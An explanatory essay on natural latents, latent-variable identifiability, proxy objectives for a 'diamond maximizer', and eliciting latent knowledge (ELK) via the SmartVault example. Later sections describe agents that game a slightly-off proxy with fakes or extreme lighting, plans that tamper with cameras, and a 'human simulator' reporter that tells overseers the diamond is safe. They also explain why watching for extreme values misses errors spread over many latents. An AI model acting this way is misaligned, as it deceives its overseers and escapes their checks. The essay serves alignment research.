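The guarantee works in only one direction. Alice's temperature is a function of Bob's list of molecules, but not the reverse. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the guarantee could help scientists, who cannot know what concepts later theories will use. If a later theory makes the same predictions as the old one about two parts of the world, and its latents account for everything that connects those parts, a natural latent in the old theory will have a counterpart in the new one.

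### The approximate theorem and two batches of coin flips

The theorem also holds approximately. Let δ be the mutual information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know M, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the entropy that R still has once we know X₁ or X₂. We first divide the uncertainty about R into the part that X₁ removes and the part that remains:

H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + ε₁.

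Given M, R can share at most as much information with X₁ as X₂ does, plus whatever part of R we cannot compute from X₂:

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₂) ≤ δ + ε₂.

Together, these give H(R | M) ≤ δ + ε₁ + ε₂. If M mediates almost perfectly and R is almost redundant, M determines R almost completely.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. Let R be the median of the first batch, which shows whether most of its flips were heads. We can compute R exactly from the first batch and usually guess it correctly from the second.

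The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about R. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, since their two batches may well have different majorities. Wentworth and Lorell use the larger of ε₁ and ε₂ twice, so their bound on the uncertainty about R given the bias is 0.12 bits. Here ε₁ is zero, so treating the two errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

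For a latent with distinct, countable values, such as this median, low entropy in this sense means that some function gives the right answer with high probability. The best guess is wrong with probability at most half the entropy in bits, or about 3 per cent here. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that low entropy may not guarantee such a function in general.

The median is nearly redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it does not mediate. Batches from coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 nearly always have the same median, although they look very different. Two batches from the same coin share about 3.9 bits of information, and knowing the median still leaves about 2.9. The exact bias mediates but is not redundant, because no finite batch determines all its digits. We can try rounding the bias as a compromise, but coarse rounding leaves much of the shared information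 unexplained, and with fine rounding the batches often give different last digits.

### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts satisfy a strict equation, r₁(X₁) = r₂(X₂), and are otherwise independent. Even a little noise can rule this out. Suppose two sensors report whether a lamp is on, and they disagree 1 per cent of the time. All four combinations of readings are possible, so r₁ and r₂ can always be equal only if both are the same constant, which does not explain why the sensors usually agree. The first sensor's reading is still a good approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and if the lamp is on half the time, the second sensor leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

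*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) reports a similar result for jointly Gaussian variables. Unless some of the variables are exact functions of others, any latent that meets the exact redundancy condition is independent of the whole system. When the two parts share many features, the best approximate natural latent keeps only the strongly correlated ones.

A looser definition, called a stochastic natural latent, requires each of the three variables (the two parts and the latent) to mediate between the other two, but neither part has to determine the latent. This makes such latents relatively easy to look for in data, but the translation guarantee above uses the stricter definition. Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025) proves that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter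 kind does too.

Alfred and Jeremy found a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026. Therefore, if a search finds a stochastic natural latent in a data set, the next step is to compute the corresponding function of the parts.

### Models that almost agree

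The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had already constructed a counterexample for predictions that agree only approximately in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024).

Suppose someone sends a random million-bit message through a channel. Alice is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the message, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated random noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. In Alice's model, the whole message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. In Bob's model, the message and output are almost independent, so an empty latent is natural with a similarly small error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their natural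 latents differ by a million bits.

Small differences in prediction can add up to a large divergence. If two models differ by 0.01 bits per photograph, and the photographs are independent, the total reaches 50 bits after 5,000 photographs. The earlier theorems on trained networks had a related problem, because a small divergence between predictions did not guarantee similar representations.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers several repairs. One is to measure the distance between models differently, but the authors want to keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it connects their work to information theory and thermodynamics. Another is to assume a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. A third is to construct the latent by redrawing each part of the data at random given the other parts. Alice and Bob then still disagree about how likely each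 value of the latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A month later, the authors proved a general bound for this construction. They call the bound mediocre because the error grows with the number of parts.

Some readers doubted that the counterexample reveals a defect. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can change how a whole field thinks about the brain, so a little evidence should sometimes lead to very different concepts. The authors replied only that their example grew out of a similar one this reader mentioned. Another reader worried that the result undermines using natural latents to specify which concept we mean when we instruct an AI system. The first reader replied that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that people and AI systems with similar evidence probably do not differ in this way. This is plausible,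 but the theorem does not prove it. A sensible agent might also keep the two hypotheses separate, with a latent for each, instead of seeking one that covers both.

### Dividing the world into parts

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data. We divided the gas by region of the container. Suppose we instead let X₁ be the positions of all the molecules and X₂ their velocities. In an ideal gas at equilibrium, the molecules are spread evenly through the container at any temperature, so their positions carry no information about the temperature. The positions and velocities are independent, and the only natural latents are constants. The temperature is therefore no longer a natural latent, even though the gas and the predictions are the same as before.

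Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts, because larger parts provide more information and give better error bounds. For example, 500 rolls of a loaded die give a much better estimate of how it is loaded than a single roll does.

Adragna raises the opposite concern, that every data set contains a huge number of natural latents. All the dogs in a collection share whatever makes them dogs, but the grey dogs with three legs also share those two features, and every other subset may have something in common. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets. The theorem does not determine which of these groupings an AI system will use. One possible answer is that some latents are natural across far more of the world than others, which would make them more useful for prediction. "Dog" applies to many more animals than "grey dog with three legs".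 This is a reason to expect some concepts to be more common, but it does not guarantee that a given model has them.

### Finding the translation

Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem proves only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. If Bob's latent is a reversibly encrypted copy of the temperature, the temperature is a function of that latent, but we may have no practical way to compute it without the key. Bob's model also doesn't need a separate variable for temperature. The information could be spread over millions of numbers that describe molecules. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

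Informal arguments also suggest that many systems will represent natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two parts of the data are related, so storing it makes good use of limited capacity. It also contains everything that we can read from either part alone, which is useful to a system that must work when one input fails. However, the evidence that separately trained networks converge on the same concepts is mixed.

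If we can compute a natural latent from our own model, we can try to learn the translation from examples. We would give both models the same observations, record the temperature our model computes, and train a third network to predict it from Bob's latent. The theorem guarantees that a correct function exists, but training may not find it, and a function that fits the examples may be wrong for observations unlike them.

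## What the theorems imply for finding a diamond variable

No published identifiability theorem is about diamond maximizers, so applying the guarantees to one takes some deduction. Even if all of a theorem's assumptions hold and the amount of diamond is one of N latents, the programmers still have to find that latent in the learned representation. To do that, they need photographs labelled with the true amount of diamond.

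### Labels for each class of ambiguity

The table gives the number of labels for a scene with a thousand latents. These numbers are deduced from the definitions, not taken from published results. They assume that the latents are independent and that the labels are exact and measured in standard deviations from the average.

| The latents are identifiable up to | Still unknown about diamond | Labels needed |
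|---|---|---|
| A signed permutation | Its coordinate and sign | 1 |
| Element-wise transformations | Its coordinate, sign and scale | About 10 for the coordinate and sign, more for the scale |
| Orthogonal transformations | Its direction | 1,000 |
| Linear transformations | Its direction, units and zero point | 1,001 |
| Blocks, with diamond alone in one | Its sign and scale | 2 for the sign, more for the scale |
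| Blocks, with diamond among other latents | A curved function of the whole block | No fixed number |

Under element-wise recovery, people can find the diamond coordinate by ranking ten photographs by the amount of diamond. The diamond coordinate puts them in the same order or exactly the reverse. An unrelated coordinate has a 2/10! chance of doing this, or about one in 1.8 million, so the chance that any of the 999 wrong coordinates passes is about one in 1,800. Finding the scale is harder, because ten exact amounts fix the curve relating the coordinate to the amount of diamond at only ten points. For rooms with more diamond than any labelled room, we know only that they have more.

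Real labels contain errors, so Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, fit a regression for each concept, with a penalty that favours using a single learned coordinate. The number of labels that guarantees a correct match grows with the logarithm of the number of latents. In the simplest version of their formula, at 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee takes about 1.8 times as many labels for a thousand latents as for ten. The theorem requires correlations between coordinates to be below about 0.07, so it does not cover the jeweller who buys brighter lamps when she has more diamonds. In tests, however, the method tolerated higher correlations.

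Labels cannot make up for an encoder that recovers the latents poorly. In one test with ten latents, 20 labels were enough to match a good encoder's coordinates to the latents almost without error. With a worse encoder, the same method mismatched 41 per cent of the coordinates. Ten thousand labels corrected the matching, but the matched coordinates still predicted the latents with an R² of only 0.28, compared with 0.77 for the good encoder.

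Finding the diamond variable takes many more labels if the latents are identified only up to a rotation. The amount of diamond is then a weighted sum of all N coordinates, z₁ = q·h, where the unknown vector q has length 1. Each exact label gives one equation, so N independent labels determine q. With n < N labels and Gaussian latents, the shortest vector that fits the labels has an expected squared cosine of n/N with the true direction. For a thousand latents, 100 labels typically leave an error of 72 degrees, and 970 labels still leave an error of 10 degrees. If each label is wrong by about half a standard deviation, reducing the error to 10 degrees takes about 9,000 labels.

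Removing the rotation first therefore helps, as DSReg does when the latents have different footprints. One can also replace exact labels with selected collections of photographs, as in the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues.

### An error of ten degrees

An error of 10 degrees may seem small. Suppose the estimated diamond variable leans 10 degrees towards the lighting:

m = z₁ cos 10° + z₂ sin 10° = 0.985z₁ + 0.174z₂.

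In ordinary rooms, m has a correlation of 0.985 with diamond, which would satisfy most researchers. If an agent maximizes m with limited resources, so that z₁² + 0.01z₂² can be at most 1, it can increase diamond by one standard deviation or lamplight by ten.

m is largest when a small increase in either latent raises m in proportion to how much of the limit it uses up, which gives z₂/z₁ = 100 tan 10° = 17.6. Substituting this into the limit gives z₁ = 0.49 and z₂ = 8.7. The agent gets less than half the diamond it could have had, in an extremely bright room, but m is 2.0, compared with 0.985 for the plan that yields the most diamond.

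The same calculation for other angles shows how weakly the correlation in ordinary rooms predicts the outcome:

| Angle of error | Correlation with diamond | Diamond obtained | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1° | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| 5° | 0.996 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.49 | 8.7 |
| 45° (glitter) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The result depends on how easy it is to increase the other latent. If the coefficient of z₂² falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the 10-degree error leaves only 0.06 units of diamond.

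Watching for extreme values catches the problem only if the error involves few latents. If the same 10 degrees are spread evenly over 999 other latents, each as easy for the agent to change as the lighting, the agent again ends up with 0.49 units of diamond. But each of the other latents moves by only 0.28 standard deviations, which nobody would find suspicious.

The planning theorem of Klindt and colleagues does not help, because it requires a rotation-invariant cost and a diamond count is not rotation-invariant. Their bound for imperfect training does not help either, because it limits only the average error. In this example, the average squared difference between m and z₁ is 0.03 in ordinary rooms, but the difference is 1.5 in the room the agent chooses.

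### Fakes

Most of the theorems assume that the mixing function is invertible, and a good fake violates this assumption. Let z₃ be the amount of cubic zirconia, a cheap crystal that looks like diamond, and suppose photographs depend only on the total, s = z₁ + z₃. Then no encoder can distinguish a room of diamonds from a room with the same amount of zirconia.

The failure may not show up in training. If no training photograph contains a fake, s equals the amount of diamond, the mixing function is invertible on the data, and a theorem can guarantee perfect recovery. The guarantee no longer holds once the program makes fakes. If z₁² + 0.01z₃² can be at most 1, a program that maximizes s makes 0.1 units of diamond and 9.95 of zirconia, so 99 per cent of its stones are fake.

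In *CaRiNG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that real observations often lose information, for instance when a camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image. They study sequences of observations in which the mixing function is not invertible. Earlier frames could help if they show somebody swapping the stones for fakes, but not if the fakes were there from the start.

More sensors can also help. Diamond conducts heat far better than zirconia, so a heat probe distinguishes them. Photographs and probe readings together may make the mixing function invertible again. But a fake that also conducts heat well would pass both tests, so a program that maximizes a variable based on these sensors may make whichever fake is easiest to produce.

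Interventions have a different advantage. If experimenters randomly place diamonds in some rooms and fakes in others, they know what they placed even when the photographs are identical. A learner can use their records to find a variable that responds to diamonds and not to fakes, but only if some sensor reading differs between the two.

Natural latents also depend on the sensors. Two photographs of the same stones share the total s, which includes fakes, so the natural latent is the amount of apparent diamond. It would be the amount of real diamond only if both instruments responded to diamond and not to fakes.

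### Rooms that do not occur in the data

The theorems apply only where there are data, so two encoders can agree on every room with up to 100 carats of diamond and differ completely on a room with 1,000. This problem is easy to miss when the latents are Gaussian, because they can take any value and infinite data would cover them all. But lighting at least 8.7 standard deviations above average occurs in about one room in 600 quadrillion, and no real data set contains such a room.

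Extrapolation is safe if each permitted function's values in one region determine its values everywhere, as with linear functions. Ordinary neural networks do not have this property.

The amount of diamond may also have the wrong distribution for some theorems. Klindt and colleagues argue that latents that matter for a task are often sums of many small contributions, which tend towards a Gaussian. The amount of diamond is a sum over atoms, but the atoms do not arrive independently. A one-carat stone adds roughly 10²² carbon atoms at once, and most rooms have no diamond at all. The distribution therefore has a spike at zero and a long tail, so theorems that need Gaussian latents or a smooth density do not apply.

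### Diamond in a model made of atoms

So far we have assumed that the amount of diamond is one of the latents. But in a model of atoms, it is a function of many latents, much as voltage is a function of temperature and current in the circuit example. In *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) note that most causal methods assume the data are as fine-grained as the true causal factors, and that this assumption often fails in AI tasks.

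Element-wise recovery of the atoms would not be enough to count diamonds. Suppose a learner recovers the three position coordinates of every atom, each on its own distorted scale and in unknown order. Neighbouring atoms in a diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, but we cannot compute distances until we know which three coordinates belong to the same atom and have undone each coordinate's distortion. To count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others, we would also need to know which atoms are carbon.

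A coarser model with its own diamond variable would avoid this work. The results of Li and colleagues on causal abstractions suggest that we can expect one when the available interventions can change the atoms in diamonds separately from everything else.

### The diamond in the vault

A second thought experiment about a diamond raises the same problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a building called the SmartVault, whose many sensors and actuators guard a diamond. A trained network, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. A search procedure then chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

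Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting this information out of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider training a second network, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

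People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, and two very different reporters fit them:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage.

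The translator and the simulator give the same answers wherever people can see what happened, so they have the same training loss. If a plan hides a theft by fooling the camera in a way no person would notice, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the human answers contain mistakes, the simulator fits the training data better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

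We can deduce that the labels do not identify the reporter, so perfect recovery of the latents would not solve ELK by itself. Suppose the predictor's latents are known up to a rotation and the reporter must be a weighted sum of them. A thousand labels determine the weights only if the labelled examples give enough independent constraints. If no labelled room contains a fake, any weight on the fake variable fits the labels equally well, however many there are.

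### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for a conceivable case in which it fails. They recommend installing many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

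Better-informed people can label harder cases. For example, an operator who tampers with the camera knows the truth even though the footage is misleading. This corresponds to an intervention on fakes. A reporter that simulates somebody who only watches the footage gets these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed person would still fit the labels, and would fail on plans that use physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict may take much less computation than producing knowledge that people can understand.

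People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so they would know how to label only the footage. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. They worry less about a neat replacement, such as atoms for solid objects, than about messy internal variables that do not correspond to any human abstraction.

Another approach is to choose between reporters by their internal structure. The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only definitions of a few concepts, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. However, the definitions get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning does not. A penalty on computation has a similar weakness, although the translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already made.

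The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the footage.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, though they find it plausible that training would often produce the direct translator.

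### Correct feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into theorems. It defines an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, and a robustly capable agent as one that achieves the best possible training score even when the distribution of any variable changes.

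If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between agents equally capable in training may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, a model trained on correct human judgments of simple code may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether an engineer would approve it. These predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

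The second theorem gives no probability for this failure, and it does not apply to methods that examine an agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so the result holds even without ontology mismatch. A separate diamond coordinate would therefore not make an agent's answers honest, but programmers who know which coordinate it is could read it directly instead of asking the agent.

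*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence how a language model generalizes by training it under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and asking it to meet an ideal evaluator's standard when it is in use. This may favour honest answers, but the model never sees feedback from an ideal evaluator, so it still has to extrapolate.

### Can an algorithm extend the concept by itself?

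Some alignment researchers doubt that any algorithm can learn to extend a concept safely from a finite set of easy cases. Their argument concerns algorithms that must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people could not label.

Since the new answer is certain to be right, we could add it to the labelled cases and run the algorithm again. If we can always find a predictor with suitable internal variables, the process stops only when it has settled every case. Some of those cases depend on what we value. Surgery that turned a dog into its mirror image would leave every organ intact, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth, whereas a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The easy labels contain no information about which changes matter to us, so the doubters suspect, but have not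 proved, that no such algorithm exists.

Critics reply that repetition cannot create evidence. If the easy cases contain enough information to settle a hard one, a single pass could in principle have used it. Requiring certainty is also unrealistic. If each round independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, a thousand rounds would all be correct only 37 per cent of the time. The assumption that a suitable predictor is always available is also very strong, and without it the process may stop early.

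For a diamond maximizer, the most useful reply is to let the algorithm output "ambiguous". A planner can then avoid strange cases and choose futures in which the output is clearly "yes". If it can make ordinary crystals, it does not have to classify diamond dust. But this does not protect against a good fake, because an algorithm that has learned the wrong concept will confidently output "yes".

### When the model of the world changes

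Finding the diamond variable once may not be enough, because the program may later replace its model. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei define diamond in a model where carbon atoms are basic objects. Experiments then reveal nuclei and electrons, and the new model has no basic carbon atoms. A person would redefine carbon as anything with six protons in its nucleus. Getting a program to do the same is the utility rebinding problem, and it has no accepted general solution.

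A program that could consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms would do worse. Its simplest explanation for quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, made of such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the program's webcam. The program would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer, and its behavior in our world would be hard to predict.

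Carbon-14 shows why more data might not settle the new definition. It behaves chemically like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. One rule counts every nucleus with six protons as carbon, and another excludes those with eight neutrons. They disagree about only one carbon atom in a trillion or so, and someone has to choose between them. The definition of the diamond maximizer's goal includes carbon-14, but people could write it that way only because they already knew about neutrons.

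A program could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revises its physics, so new physics is not the most likely cause of such a change. A realistic program would also use several levels of description at once, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and its goal would have to keep referring to diamond as the program moved between them. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a natural latent would have a counterpart in a suitable new model, but the programmers would still have to find that counterpart.

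### A hypothesis space that people can read

One proposal is to restrict the program to models whose structure we understand. Unlike the arbitrary programs AIXI considers, a dynamic Bayesian network represents how variables influence one another over time, so a goal can refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. With a richer modeling language that can describe objects and categories, the best model of the world might already contain a category for diamond, in a list we know how to read.

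The programmers could also search for diamond by its structure, looking for objects made of six particles of one kind and six of another, surrounded by six of a third, and bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedral arrangement. The particle counts distinguish diamond from silicon crystals, which have the same arrangement. When the model changes, the program can repeat the search, so nobody has to find the diamond variable again by hand.

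Restricting models to a chosen language, like restricting the mixing function, excludes most of the models that would fit the data. It has the same weakness, because the true world may not have a natural description in that language. A Bayesian network can represent a computer that runs an unreadable model, and the diamonds would then be hidden inside that model. Searching for the causes of diamond pictures doesn't single out the diamond either, because the camera, the lamp and a good fake are also causes.

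When a search finds several candidates, the program could ask its programmers which one they meant instead of averaging over the candidates. This works best when the choice of candidate affects what the program does and the programmers can understand how the candidates differ. The programmers could settle whether carbon-14 counts by answering a few questions, but they cannot recognize a fake that they have no means of detecting. The program must also be able to find its programmers after its model changes. If its goal describes them as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has to solve the rebinding problem before it can ask them.
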